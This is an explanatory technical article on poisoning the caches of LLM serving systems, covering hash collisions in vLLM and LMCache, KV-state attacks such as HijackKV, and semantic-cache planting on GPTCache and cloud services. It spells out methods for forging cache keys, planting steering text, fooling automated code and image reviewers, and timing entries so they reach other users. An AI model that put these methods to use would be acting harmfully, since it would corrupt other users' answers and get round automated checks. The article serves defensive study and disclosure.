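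One vLLM user may have met a collision by accident. In a large batch of summaries, "London is the capital of" in one text turned into "London is my favourite", a phrase from another text in the batch. The vLLM developer russellb (2025), in *[Core] Improve hash collision avoidance in prefix caching* replied that a collision was possible. The user had seen the problem only with Python 3.12, but that version made collisions predictable without making them more frequent. Nobody established the cause, but a different bug seems more likely, since the odds of a collision were one in a trillion requests. The user was also running a feature that guesses several tokens ahead by copying phrases, and a compressed model that sometimes malfunctioned.

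### Replacing part of a system prompt

Wu, Ying and colleagues, who presented their work at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, tested the attack on their own machines, running the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on vLLM 0.6.4 and Python 3.12. Their target was the system prompt that xAI has published for its chatbot Grok.

The date in that prompt sits in a block of its own, after 912 other tokens. The researchers wrote a substitute block in which they used twelve tokens to tell the model that a popular Python package had been renamed, and four filler tokens to give the block the same key as the genuine one. Finding the filler took about 30 minutes on two ordinary processor cores, which would cost about $0.05 at Amazon's cloud prices. Prompts with the genuine date then hit the substitute every time.

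Users who send the genuine prompt can't see the change. The model still processes their question afresh, but against KV state in which the attacker's sentence has replaced the date. A programmer who asks for code could get a program that installs the attacker's package. The researchers found that the planted text altered later answers, but they don't report how often the model followed it. The answer can also differ from the one the attacker's prompt would have produced, because it depends on both the planted state and the victim's own tokens.

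### The first writer wins

The attacker has to store the substitute before the genuine block is cached. Otherwise, the attacker's colliding prompt hits the genuine block, and the cache returns that block's state and stores nothing new. A popular system prompt is in constant use, so its blocks never become the least recently used and are not evicted. Kettle's web attacks faced the same obstacle, but a cached web page expires after a set time, while a block of KV state stays for as long as people keep using it.

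This protection fails when the system prompt includes the date. Wu, Ying and colleagues found that Grok and the chat services of OpenAI, Kimi and Qwen put a timestamp in their built-in system prompts, so part of the prompt changes once a day. Because an attacker knows the next day's date, they can find the filler well in advance. Shortly before midnight, they send the substitute for the next day's block, which no honest user has yet caused the service to compute. They must send it late enough that it isn't evicted before the first real user arrives. After midnight, the constant traffic that used to protect the genuine prompt keeps the poisoned block in the cache, possibly for the whole day.

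The researchers did not try this on a live service, and they could not examine the hash functions that OpenAI and Google use. A large service also runs many copies of its model, and unless the copies share their stored state, the attacker poisons only those that the planted prompts reach. A restart or a new version of the system prompt creates the same gap as midnight does, but outsiders rarely know when one is coming.

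Attackers can fool an automated reviewer without having to store an entry before an honest user does. In the code-review test described earlier, the attacker created both the harmless file and the malicious one, so no honest user could have stored either first. The harmless file differed from the malicious one mainly by a comment with four filler tokens. The researchers say an attacker could do the same to an automated payment-approval system by planting a colliding prompt that asks for approval, though they did not build one.

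### Pictures whose shape the key left out

vLLM's second flaw, CVE-2025-46722, was in the input to its image hash. vLLM hashed images with BLAKE3, a cryptographic function with no known collisions, but passed in only the raw pixel values. According to OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025), this left out the width and height. This is the serialisation mistake described earlier, and a failure of premise 2.

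Colour caused the same problem. Some image formats store a number for each pixel and a separate table, the palette, that gives the colour for each number. Suppose a picture uses 1 for letters and 2 for the background. One palette could make the letters white on black, while another could make the letters and background the same colour. vLLM hashed only the pixel numbers, which are identical in both cases. Videos and other multidimensional data had the same weakness, since vLLM flattened them into a single row of values before hashing. Sound was safe because vLLM's audio loader already produces a single row.

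Wu, Ying and colleagues tested this with an imaginary club of cat lovers that used Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct to keep pictures of dogs off its site. The model recognised a dog in an ordinary photograph. The researchers then emptied the cache and submitted the same pixels with a different width and height, which scrambled the picture beyond recognition, and the model found no dog. When they submitted the original photograph again, it matched the stored entry and the model passed it. Creating the collision took no computation beyond changing two numbers.

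OSV lists versions 0.7.0 to 0.8.5 as affected, although the researchers name 0.6.4 as the version they tested. Version 0.9.0 contains the repair.

SGLang, another program for running models, computed a 256-bit cryptographic hash (SHA-256) of each picture but kept only 30 bits so that the number would fit where the software needed it. That was too few to prevent collisions. A later version kept 64 bits, but the researchers still produced two colliding pictures by adjusting the last few pixels. For pictures already on the graphics processor, SGLang used a simplified, reversible function, so an attacker could construct a match directly.

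### Sixteen bits for a picture

LMCache stores vLLM's KV state outside the GPU, so that it lasts longer and several machines can use it. It computes its own keys, and according to LMCache (2025), these at first represented pictures only by their placeholder tokens, so two prompts with the same text and different pictures matched. vLLM had a hash for every picture, but LMCache did not use it. The project warned that one user could receive the stored state of another user's picture, and it treated pictures as incompatible with LMCache until it had a solution.

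LMCache version 0.3.1, released in July 2025, overwrote each picture's placeholder tokens with a number derived from vLLM's hash. This sped up prompts with repeated pictures. In LMCache's test, a prompt of about 16,000 tokens took 18 seconds the first time and one second the next. But the number had only 16 bits, taken from a 128-bit hash, so LMCache could distinguish at most 65,536 pictures.

A bug report from May 2026, VulDB's *LMCache 729ff73 Cache poisoning*, explains how soon two pictures are likely to get the same value. With N possible values, the chance that n pictures all get different ones is roughly e^(−n²/2N), because each new picture has to avoid the values of all the earlier ones. The average number of pictures until the first repeat is about √(πN/2), or 321 for N = 65,536. This is the birthday effect, which makes a group of 23 people more likely than not to include two with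 the same birthday.

The reporter measured averages of 258 and 265 in a simulation. Single runs have a standard deviation of about 168, so averages over a few runs can easily fall that far below 321.

A repeated identifier matters only if the text and the size of the pictures also match, but this is normal for a service that asks the same question about every upload. If such a service holds the state of 1,000 pictures, a new picture has a 1.5% chance of matching the wrong entry, even without an attacker. Exploiting the flaw is easy, since an attacker can try identifiers offline until one matches.

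The number of tries needed to find a collision depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker trying to slip a forbidden picture past a reviewer can alter both that picture and a harmless one, and needs any two whose keys match. To change an answer for other people, the attacker has to match the key of an entry those people will use.

| Length of hash | Where | Average tries to find any matching pair | Average tries to match one given entry |
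|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Pictures in LMCache 0.3.1 to 0.5.4 | 321 | 65,536 |
| 30 bits | Pictures in earlier SGLang | 41,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 64 bits | Pictures in later SGLang | 5.4 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 256 bits | SHA-256 in full | 4 × 10³⁸ | 10⁷⁷ |

These figures assume hash functions with no attack faster than brute force. Python's hash also has 64 bits, but it can be inverted, so it is far less secure than the third row suggests.

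The report to VulDB recommended at least 64 bits, which would end the accidental collisions. The SGLang collision shows that 64 bits would not stop someone who controls both pictures, so LMCache would be better off keeping all 128 bits that vLLM supplies.

LMCache later fixed the flaw in version 0.5.5, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026), updated on 28 October 2026. The weak function had been in every release since 0.3.1, for more than a year. vLLM's documentation also shows a copy of the function in vLLM's own LMCache integration code, but the OSV entry covers only the file in LMCache. Operators who use vLLM's copy need to check it separately.

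### How much the flaws matter

| Flaw | Premise that failed | Affected versions | Published severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable Python hash | 3 | vLLM before 0.7.2 | 2.6 (low) |
| Picture dimensions and palette missing | 2 | vLLM 0.7.0 to 0.8.5 | 4.2 (medium) |
| 16-bit picture identifier | 3 | LMCache 0.3.1 to 0.5.4 | 1.1 (low) |

Wu, Ying and colleagues reach a very different verdict. They call all their attacks practical, and each one cost them less than a dollar.

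The low score for the Python flaw reflects the view of vLLM's developers. When proposing the fix, russellb wrote that there "doesn't seem to be much value to an attacker in doing this" and asked reviewers to weigh the severity against the disruption of changing the code. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation in February 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183* shows no separate score from NIST, the US standards institute, so the 2.6 comes only from the advisory.

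The score combines several ratings. The advisory's author rated the attack as hard to carry out and the damage to the integrity of answers as low, and judged that the victim must take some action. The experiments partly undermine the first rating because the search for a collision takes half an hour, but the attacker still has to know the exact system prompt, share a cache with the victims and write first. The victim only has to send the chatbot a message, which every user does anyway. The damage rating is the hardest to defend, since an attacker who can insert a sentence into a system prompt can influence every answer. Raising only that rating to "high" lifts the score to 4.8. Also rating the attack as easy and as needing no special action by the victim lifts it to 6.5.

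The developers' judgement was reasonable for the case they had in mind, in which one user spoils another's results. Few strangers share a cache on a company's internal server, and an attacker there gains little. The judgement doesn't fit an automated reviewer, because someone who wants malicious code or a banned picture approved has an obvious motive, writes both colliding entries and doesn't have to race anyone. For operators who use a model this way, the researchers' assessment is the better guide.

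The picture flaw's score has a similar gap. It counts a small loss of confidentiality and availability but no loss of integrity, although Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* describes the flaw as letting an attacker poison the cache, and the dog photograph passed a check that it should have failed. For the LMCache flaw, the reporter proposed 7.4 because anybody who can send pictures to the service can attack it over the network. The published entry rates it 1.1 and describes the attack as local and difficult, without explaining why. If the service accepts pictures from the public, the reporter's description seems more accurate.

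### The repairs and what they cost

vLLM's first repair, in version 0.7.2, changed the starting value from `None` to the text "None". Python adds its random seed to the hash of a text, so the keys differ each time vLLM starts, and an attacker can no longer compute them in advance. This takes no extra time. Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that an attacker who has to guess would need about a trillion messages to produce one collision, at a cost of about $88 million.

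The repair works only if the seed stays secret, and it prevents servers with different seeds from sharing entries, because they give the same prompt different keys. Operators who want their machines to share KV state therefore set the seed by hand. For example, AMD's *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache* describes tests in which the seed was set to 0 on every run, so it was not secret. The researcher who reported the Python flaw found a similar one in AIBrix, a program for running vLLM on many machines. *Vllm aibrix 0.2.0 prefix cache reuse* (kexinoh, 2025) proposes a random seed shared by the whole cluster, so that the machines can use each other's entries but outsiders cannot predict the keys.

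The stronger repair is a hash function that stays safe even if the attacker knows everything about it. russellb had already named SHA-256 as the best solution but worried about speed and memory. A month later dr75 (2025), in *Support SHA256 as hash function in prefix caching*, measured the cost for a prompt of 50,000 tokens, which has 3,125 blocks:

| Processor | Python's `hash()` | SHA-256, including serialisation | Extra time |
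|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M2 | 0.67 ms | 3.57 ms | 2.9 ms |
| Intel Xeon, 2.2 GHz | 1.54 ms | 7.79 ms | 6.25 ms |

On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor, the first token of the answer to such a prompt takes about 1.6 seconds even with prefix caching, so the extra time adds 0.2% to 0.4%. Generating the answer adds even less, about 0.1 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens, according to one estimate in *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a discussion on vLLM's forum.

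About half of the extra work is serialisation, because SHA-256 accepts only a string of bytes and vLLM must first convert the parent key, the tokens and the extras into one. In one test on the forum, SHA-256 took 2.0 milliseconds by itself, 4.0 with pickle, Python's standard serialiser, and 10.3 with JSON, a common text format. A faster combination existed, but its serialiser could not handle numbers longer than 64 bits, and the new keys are longer than that.

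SHA-256 keys use negligible memory. Each takes 32 bytes, while the KV state of a 16-token block takes more than four megabytes, based on Nixon and colleagues' figures for MiniMax-M2.5.

vLLM added SHA-256 as an option in version 0.8.3, and an earlier edition of its documentation advised operators with several customers to turn it on. It has been the default since version 0.11. With SHA-256, an attacker would need about 10⁷⁷ tries to match a given block, even if they know the starting value. That value is no longer secret by default. According to the release notes for a later version, it is now the same everywhere unless changed, so that machines can share entries without a hand-set seed.

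That is safe with SHA-256, but vLLM also offers xxHash, a faster function that is not cryptographic. An operator who selects it now combines a weaker hash with a public starting value, as in the 2025 flaw, although this xxHash has 128 bits instead of 64. vLLM's documentation warns of wrong matches and leaks between customers. There is little reason to risk this, since SHA-256 takes only a few milliseconds on a very long prompt.

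SGLang keeps stored prompts in a tree and compares the tokens themselves instead of hashing them, and Wu, Ying and colleagues list it as not vulnerable to prefix collisions. Most other programs use hashes because a hash table is simpler and machines can exchange short keys more easily than whole prompts. The researchers considered collisions possible in the hash functions used by AIBrix, LMDeploy, Alibaba's rtp-llm and Hugging Face's TGI as well. By the time of their paper, vLLM and AIBrix had fixed their prefix keys, and the developers of LMDeploy and rtp-llm had confirmed the reports.

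The picture flaw needed a separate fix, because a better hash function doesn't help if the palette and dimensions are never hashed. vLLM now converts every picture to one standard colour format before hashing, which removes the palette, and includes the dimensions in the bytes it hashes. It also hashes the shape of videos and other arrays. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's program for running models, adopted the method in full. The old method, hashing the raw pixels alone, is common elsewhere. Wu, Ying and colleagues found it in Apple's ml-ferret and Hugging Face's diffusers, and were still in contact with projects that used it when they published.

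## Reusing model state outside the context that produced it

An exact prefix cache reuses KV state only when everything before it is the same. Many services would save more computation without that condition, because the same texts recur at different places in their prompts. A chatbot that answers from a collection of documents retrieves several passages for each question, and two questions often share passages in a different order. *Position-independent reuse* looks up a passage's KV state by the passage's text alone, wherever it appears in the prompt. But that state also depends on the text that came before the passage when the model processed it, so reusing it can carry the effects of one user's text into another user's prompt.

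### Why services want it

Suppose the railway's chatbot keeps its rules in three chunks, or short passages: A on tickets, B on refunds and C on bicycles. For Ana's question, it puts them in the prompt in the order A, B, C, and for Ben's, in the order A, C, B. A prefix cache can then reuse only A for Ben. If each chunk has 500 tokens, the model has to process 1,000 of Ben's 1,500 tokens again, even though it has just processed the same text for Ana. LMCache illustrates the problem with the same two orders.

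Yao, Ray and colleagues (2024) report in *CacheBlend* that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one A40 data-centre graphics processor needs about six seconds to read a 4,000-token prompt before it can produce a word. They also found that retrieving more chunks improves answers to questions that draw on several documents, until too much text makes the answers worse. Services therefore have good reason to include many chunks, but a prefix cache saves the work on only the first one.

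Agents have a similar problem whenever new material enters the prompt before material that stays the same. LMCache's *accelerating openclaw agents with cacheblend* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the user's question comes between the system prompt and a supporting document, so every new question makes the prefix cache miss the whole document.

### How CacheBlend joins stored chunks

CacheBlend, which Yao and colleagues built on top of vLLM, would prepare Ben's prompt in four steps:

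1. It cuts the prompt into chunks, hashes the text of each one and looks up the stored KV state under that hash.
2. It corrects the positions. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its attention key through an angle that depends on the position. C began at token 1,001 in Ana's prompt and begins at token 501 in Ben's, so CacheBlend turns C's stored attention keys back by the difference. The attention values need no change.
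3. It runs all the tokens through the start of the model and finds those whose fresh state differs most from the stored state.
4. In each later layer it recomputes only those tokens, which now take account of everything before them in Ben's prompt, and it narrows the selection slightly as it goes. All other tokens keep their stored state.

Steps 3 and 4 make up *selective recomputation*, and answers are worse without it. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many more World Cup goals Messi has scored than Ronaldo, and each player's record is in a separate chunk. A model that reads the whole prompt answers correctly. If the service only joins the two stored states, the model gives a rambling, wrong answer because it never processed either chunk with the other in context.

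Recomputing a few tokens is usually enough because most tokens draw little from other chunks. In the tests, 10% to 15% of tokens differed much more than the rest, and recomputing 10% to 20% preserved the quality of the answers. The default is 15%, or about 150 of the 1,000 tokens that moved in Ben's prompt. Compared with processing everything afresh, the wait for the first token fell by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3, and quality scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by no more than 0.01 to 0.03. Recomputation can run while the stored state loads, so it need not add any delay. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a 4,000-token context, recomputation takes 3 milliseconds per layer, while reading the layer's state from a solid-state drive takes 16.

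### Two caches for one text

Write KV(C) for the state of C when the model processes it alone, and KV(C after A, B) for its state when A and B come first. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, call KV(C) the *plain* cache of the text and KV(C after A, B) a *conditioned* one. Both belong to exactly the same tokens, but the numbers in them differ. Leaving out the system prompt, which Ana and Ben share, the three chunks compare like this:

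| Chunk | State from Ana's prompt (A, B, C) | State Ben's prompt should have (A, C, B) | Plain state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | KV(A) | KV(A) | KV(A) |
| B | KV(B after A) | KV(B after A, C) | KV(B) |
| C | KV(C after A, B) | KV(C after A) | KV(C) |

If the service stores the state that Ana's prompt produced, only the state for A is correct for Ben. The lookup cannot detect this, because the cache key for C is the hash of C's text, whatever comes before it. The earlier context is therefore an unkeyed input, like the header that Carla used against the timetable page. An exact prefix cache avoids the problem by including the previous block's key in the hash for each new block. If CacheBlend did the same, C would match only after A and B, and the service would be doing prefix caching again.

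Zhang, Wang and colleagues put different texts in front of the same passage and found that its attention keys changed by about 50% and its attention values by about 25%. When they instead added random noise to the keys and values, a 20% change was enough to alter the model's output.

Random changes would mostly spoil answers. An attacker needs the state to carry a particular message, and Zhu and colleagues tested whether it can. They wrote pairs of texts that were identical except for the value each one named, put each text in front of the same passage, and kept only the passage's state. The passage itself did not establish either value. In 83 of 96 pairs, the model then leaned towards the value in the discarded text. The median effect was modest. The odds of one value over the other were about 1.4 times as high when the discarded text had named the first value as when it had named the second.

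### HijackKV

HijackKV, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, exploits this. The attacker is an ordinary user who can't read or change the cache, the model or anyone else's prompt, but knows that the service uses position-independent reuse and shares entries between users. Suppose Carla picks a chunk that other people's prompts are likely to contain, such as the refund rules in B, and submits it after her own text, P. The service stores KV(B after P) under the hash of B. When Ben asks about refunds, his prompt includes B, so the lookup hits and the model answers from state that P has shaped, even though P isn't in his prompt.

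P is a string of 32 tokens that Carla finds by computer search. The search runs on her own copy of a model, swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that push the model towards the answer she wants. In one comparison, such a string succeeded every time, while a random string of the same length never did. Attacks that needed no search sometimes worked too. A plain instruction to give the wrong answer succeeded in 17.5% of cases, and about 100 tokens of ordinary misinformation in 23.5%.

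The main tests used three open models with about 8 billion parameters each (Llama-3.1, Ministral and Qwen3) and 200 questions from each of four sets, two general and two medical. The researchers picked a wrong answer for every question. The poisoned state covered 30% of the victim's context, and in most configurations the system recomputed a tenth of it. Across all 48 combinations of model, question set and reuse method, a single attempt changed the answer in 94% of cases on average, and the new answer was the one the attacker wanted in 90%. With CacheBlend's own method of choosing tokens to recompute, the attacker's answer appeared in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

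Ben doesn't have to use the wording Carla expected. With five paraphrases of each question, the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. It weakened slowly as a conversation went on, succeeding in 55% of cases after 1,024 tokens of unrelated text and 47% after 2,048. Even when the poisoned state covered only 10% of the victim's context, the attacker's answer appeared in 67% of cases on average.

Selective recomputation weakens the attack, since it replaces some of the state that P has shaped. The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with CacheBlend choosing the tokens:

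| Share of reused tokens recomputed | Correct answers without an attack | Attacker's answer under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% |
| 10% | 68% | 89% |
| 20% | 71% | 81% |
| 30% | 72% | 73% |
| 40% | 72% | 55% |
| 50% | 72% | 38% |
| All (no reuse) | 73% | Not applicable |

When the service recomputes 20% or 30% of the tokens, accuracy is almost back to normal, but the attack still succeeds about three times in four. An operator who tunes the system for accuracy has no reason to recompute more. At 50%, the attack's average success rate over three ways of choosing tokens was 39%, and the service would lose half of the computation savings it hoped for.

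These figures assume that Carla has a copy of the model she is attacking, which is realistic if the service runs a known open model but not if its model is private. When the researchers ran the search on Llama-3.1-8B and used the result against other models, the answer still changed in 62% to 97% of cases. The attacker's chosen answer appeared much less often, in about 37% of cases on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, much the same on two Qwen3 models, and only 11% on the smallest Qwen3 model.

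Existing defences did little to stop the attack. RobustKV and CachePrune delete parts of the KV state that seem likely to carry an attack, but the attack still succeeded 79% of the time after they had removed half of the state. Methods that compress KV state to save memory left the success rate at 97%, because they keep the entries that most influence the answer, and these include the attacker's.

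Recomputing the tokens that the user's question draws on most was more effective. At 20% recomputation, it cut the success rate to 49.5%, compared with 73% for a combination of two existing methods, with 15% more overhead. Even this approach had to recompute 80% of the tokens to bring the rate down to 13%. An attacker can also include recomputation in the search for P, which raised success by up to 19%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a service could refuse a stored chunk that deviates too far from its recomputed state, but they report no test of this. The limit may be hard to set, since unpoisoned chunks also change a great deal in a new context.

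As with colliding prefixes, Carla has to store her version of the chunk before an honest user does, and this is her biggest practical obstacle. The main experiments assume that she succeeds. The researchers consider the attack most practical for texts that are shared but not constantly in use, such as internal documents, code files and the skill files that agents load for particular tasks. In a test with poisoned skill files, the model produced corrupted code in 95.5% of cases. Carla could check whether a chunk is already in the cache by timing a request. In a preliminary test, a single request was enough to tell correctly 81% of the time, but the request itself can put an honest copy in the cache. The researchers did not attack a live service. Before publishing, they reported their findings to the founders of a company that sells position-independent reuse.

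### State shaped by discarded reasoning

Some systems store KV state from their own earlier answers as well as from documents. In log-augmented generation, a system saves past answers with their KV state and places the most relevant ones before a new question, which can improve the new answer. The system discards the reasoning that led to each saved answer but computes the answer's KV state after that reasoning, so the stored state is, by design, conditioned on the discarded text.

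Zhu and colleagues showed how to poison such a system through its chat interface. Carla gets the model to write an argument that reaches a wrong conclusion by quietly changing the conditions of the problem, then a second text that states the result without the argument. When she has the second text saved, the system discards the argument but keeps KV state that still reflects it. The attack takes about 10 seconds per example, compared with about 800 for HijackKV, and requires no access to a model's internals.

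The researchers tested the attack on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using graduate-level science questions and two sets of programming tasks. When the attacker knew the exact question the victim would ask, the attack succeeded in 40% to 79% of cases. The 79% figure comes from the science questions, which are multiple choice, and the models sometimes picked the attacker's option even with no attack. HijackKV succeeded in 2% to 68% of cases in the same tests and did worse in eight of the nine settings, though these tests used different models and tasks from those in its own paper, and a somewhat shorter search.

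The more realistic test used a retrieval system, in which the attacker knew only the topic and each new question retrieved the three most similar stored answers. Success rates ranged from 16% to 46% and were highest on short programming tasks, because all the tasks in a group shared the same aim and planted mistake. The researchers filled the store with their poisoned examples, so the attack would probably be less effective in a real store with many unpoisoned answers.

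Carla also has to get the system to write both texts. An automated search that worked backwards from the texts she wanted to an opening prompt found a suitable conversation within 20 calls in 91% of trials. The rate fell to 27% when the conversation needed one more round.

A widely used prompt-injection detector flagged only 1% of the stored texts. This is limited evidence that the poisoning is hard to detect, because the detector looks for hostile instructions, not mistakes. The wrong answer or faulty code is visible in the stored text, and a program that tested the code might catch much more. Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting everything that contributed to the state, including the discarded reasoning, although this adds work for every stored answer.

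### Computing each chunk alone

A service can defend against HijackKV by storing only plain state. KV(B) depends only on the text of B and the model, so nothing Carla puts in front of B can change it. It also doesn't matter whether Carla's or Ben's request comes first, because the service would store the same numbers for both. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is "less applicable" where a system encodes each chunk independently.

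Descriptions of position-independent reuse often suggest that systems already process chunks in isolation. *QCFuse* (2026) describes the technique as joining chunk states that the service computed before any question arrived. Zhu and colleagues list CacheBlend among the systems that process chunks in isolation. According to LMCache's *CacheBlend (Best Paper @ ACM EuroSys'25)* (2025), the researchers prepared the chunks for their tests in this way.

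The software that people run behaves differently. Yao and colleagues write that when a chunk is missing from the store, their implementation saves the state the model computes for it while answering the request. LMCache's *Blending*, which documents an older mode, gives an example in which a prompt containing chunks 1, 2 and 3 runs as a whole, LMCache stores the state of each chunk, and a second prompt reuses them in the order 2, 1, 3. The stored state of chunk 2 therefore reflects chunk 1, which no longer comes before it in the second prompt.

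The current version has the same weakness. LMCache's *架构与开发者指南*, a developers' guide to an earlier version, lists a separate operation for storing precomputed chunks. In the newer design, described in LMCache's *Overview*, the blending module extends the ordinary store operation and registers a fingerprint of each chunk that passes through it. State from any request can then match later requests at other positions, and the *Overview* describes no step that first computes the chunk alone. Only operators who choose this feature are exposed, since LMCache's *CacheBlend* instructs them to start the server with a special option to enable it.

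An operator could run every document through the model by itself before opening the service to users. Carla's version would then hit the plain entry and add nothing. But once the cache evicts that entry, the next request containing the chunk can store a conditioned one. To be safe, the service has to compute every entry itself and store no chunk state from ordinary requests.

This would reduce accuracy only slightly, because CacheBlend's published quality figures already come from chunks computed alone. With 15% recomputation, the loss was the 0.01 to 0.03 mentioned earlier. Recomputation is still necessary, since quality scores were 0.15 to 0.35 lower without it, according to the paper's summary.

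The main drawback is extra computation. The service would process B and C twice, once within Ana's prompt and once by themselves, which adds 1,000 tokens. For a fixed collection of documents, this happens once per chunk, and reuse soon saves more computation than was added. The approach is less attractive for agents, because their prompts are full of new text that may never recur. Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider their attack most relevant to agents.

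Computing each chunk's state separately removes the vulnerability that HijackKV exploits, but it doesn't help when the chunk's own text is malicious. Zhu and colleagues compared conditioned and plain state for the same saved answers and found that attacks succeeded more often with conditioned state for every model and task, with the widest gaps on programming. Plain state removes that advantage, but the saved answer still contains the wrong result. Using plain state would also defeat part of the purpose of log-augmented generation, which reuses conditioned state to benefit from earlier reasoning.

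The rule also has to cover blended state that the service stores. Selective recomputation adapts a plain chunk to Ben's prompt, so the blended state is conditioned on Ben's context. The earlier LMCache engine had an operation for storing "final blended chunks". If a service saved blended state under a chunk's own key, the leak would return. If it saved that state under an ordinary prefix key, a single poisoned chunk could put wrong state into the prefix cache, and an exact match would no longer guarantee the right answer.

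## Semantic caches and answers matched by similarity

Position-independent reuse requires two chunks to have identical text, and the model still processes each user's question. A semantic cache matches a new question to a similar earlier one and returns the stored answer without running the model. An attacker can therefore poison the cache by asking a question that resembles another user's but draws a different answer, without needing colliding hashes or altered KV state.

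### How the cache picks an answer

GPTCache, the first open-source semantic cache and still the largest, searches in two phases. Suppose Ben asks the railway's chatbot whether he can take a bicycle on the train. The cache first finds the five stored questions whose embeddings are closest to his. A second, more accurate model then scores how well each of the five matches Ben's question. If the highest score reaches the threshold, Ben receives the stored answer to that question.

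Wu, Wang and colleagues give the default similarity threshold as 0.8. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, give it as 0.7 but ran their own tests at 0.8. AWS, Azure and Alibaba use one embedding model for both phases, so their caches return the answer to the closest stored question if its similarity passes the threshold. The usual threshold is 0.75 on AWS and 0.8 on Azure.

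None of these designs checks the answer. The score compares two questions, and the stored answer plays no part in it.

### Close to the question, far from the answer

A planted question usually has two parts. The first repeats or paraphrases what other people will ask, so their embeddings are similar. The second steers the model towards a particular answer. Suppose Carla asks the bicycle question and adds a sentence of invented news about the railway banning bicycles. The model relies on her sentence and answers that bicycles are not allowed, and the cache stores that answer with her question. Her extra sentence reversed the answer but moved the embedding only slightly, because the question is still about bicycles on trains. When Ben asks the question without that sentence, Carla's is the best match, so the cache gives him her false answer.

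Carla doesn't need to know anything about the cache. She can copy the expected question word for word, because a text is always most similar to itself. With copied questions, Wu, Wang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.87 between the planted question and its target. When they used the cache's own embedding model to search for a closer match than the copy, the average rose to 0.94.

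### Success rates on three cloud services

Wu, Wang and colleagues took their target questions from three public datasets and made 500 attempts for each setting. In each attempt, they filled a cache with 1,000 other questions, planted an entry and asked the target question. The attempt counted as a success if a language model judged that the reply had the same meaning as the planted answer. The model agreed with human checkers in 148 of 150 cases.

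The attack succeeded 82% of the time on AWS, 89% on Azure, 87% on Alibaba and 88% on GPTCache. The researchers steered the model in three ways: with a direct request, invented background, and an instruction to ignore the question. Success rates for single methods on the cloud services ranged from 76% to 93%. The researchers attacked only applications they had set up themselves, so no real customer received a planted answer. Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised to add a warning to its documentation. AWS and Azure were still investigating when the study appeared.

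In these tests the victim's question was identical to the target. Real users vary their wording, so the researchers also had a model write 20 rewordings of each of 20 targets and tried them on GPTCache. The copied questions matched 95.7% of the rewordings and the optimised ones 70.0%, so the simpler attack reaches more users. The optimised questions did worse because optimisation fits the planted text closely to one exact wording.

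Some attempts failed because the planted question scored below the threshold or the model didn't produce the answer the attacker wanted. The rest failed because other users' entries interfered. The number of stored questions, from none to 5,000, made little difference, but success fell once their average similarity to the target passed about 0.8.

Popular questions are likely to have honest neighbours of this kind. Constant use keeps popular entries in a prefix cache, but GPTCache by default holds 1,000 entries and removes the oldest first, however often people use it. An attacker can wait for the honest entry to be removed or push it out with unrelated questions. The simulated service had 500 users who each asked 40 questions every three hours, or just under two questions a second in total. If every question missed the cache, ordinary traffic alone would replace all the entries in about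 nine minutes. The attacker's entry would be removed just as quickly, so the attacker would have to plant it again about every nine minutes.

A fixed expiry time means the attacker has to send more requests, but they cost very little. Alibaba's cache expires entries after ten seconds by default, so Carla would have to send her question about 8,600 times a day to keep an entry alive. At 1,000 tokens per request, the researchers estimate this would cost about $0.90 a day.

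One GPTCache option, meant for people who need high accuracy, makes the attack easier. It lets a user skip the lookup and get a fresh answer, which the cache still stores. An attacker who uses it can plant an entry even when an honest entry already matches the question.

### Planting hundreds of variants

Wu, Ying and colleagues planted many cache entries on a single topic. Their hypothetical attacker wanted to show a competitor's advertising to customers who tried to cancel a subscription. The researchers used a language model to write variants of the cancellation request and added steering text to each one. They then sent GPTCache 100 cancellation requests from a public customer-service dataset, with the threshold set to 0.8.

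On average, 66% of the requests hit a planted entry, and the rate reached 72% when the cache held more than 500 entries. The study's introduction gives 75% instead. Generating 500 planted questions cost about $0.75. The cache held only planted entries in these runs, so the rate would probably be lower on a busy service, where they would compete with legitimate entries.

This attack's hit rate dropped sharply at thresholds above 0.75, whereas Wu, Wang and colleagues' success rate held steady up to 0.95. This is probably because their victims asked exactly the question the attacker had copied, while the customers in this test used their own words. A strict threshold would therefore stop much of an attack that relies on guessing users' wording, but it would do little to protect questions with predictable wording, such as the suggested questions that many chatbots display.

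The researchers also tested a service that retrieves documents and adds them to the question before the cache lookup. This makes different questions more alike when they retrieve the same documents. With three retrieved dialogues in each prompt, the average similarity rose from 0.77 to 0.83, and 100 planted questions were about as effective as 500 had been without retrieval. The similarity threshold in this test was only 0.6, which also helped the attacker. But the share of hits that contained harmful content fell to 92%. The researchers attribute this to the genuine documents, which led the model to correct some of the planted answers when it first wrote them.

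### Unrelated questions and hijacked agents

Zhang, Liu and colleagues made unrelated texts match. They took malicious instructions from a set of 4,185 and searched automatically for a short string to append to each one, so that the embedding of the whole text landed near that of an ordinary question. They ran the search on a public embedding model rather than the target cache's own. After planting each text, they asked the ordinary question and judged from the response time whether it had hit the cache.

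One version of the attack checks every candidate on the real cache. This is slow, because the attacker has to wait for each failed entry to expire before trying the next. The other version filters candidates on a stand-in and uses the real cache only for a final check. The researchers tried both on 50 ordinary questions:

| Cache | Hits, checking every candidate | Hits, filtering on a stand-in | Hits with a simpler evolutionary search |
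|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 86.9% | 83.1% | 36.2% |
| Cache that reuses KV state by similarity | 85.8% | 80.4% | 34.0% |
| AWS | 80.6% | 78.2% | 12.4% |
| Azure | 88.3% | 86.7% | 15.2% |

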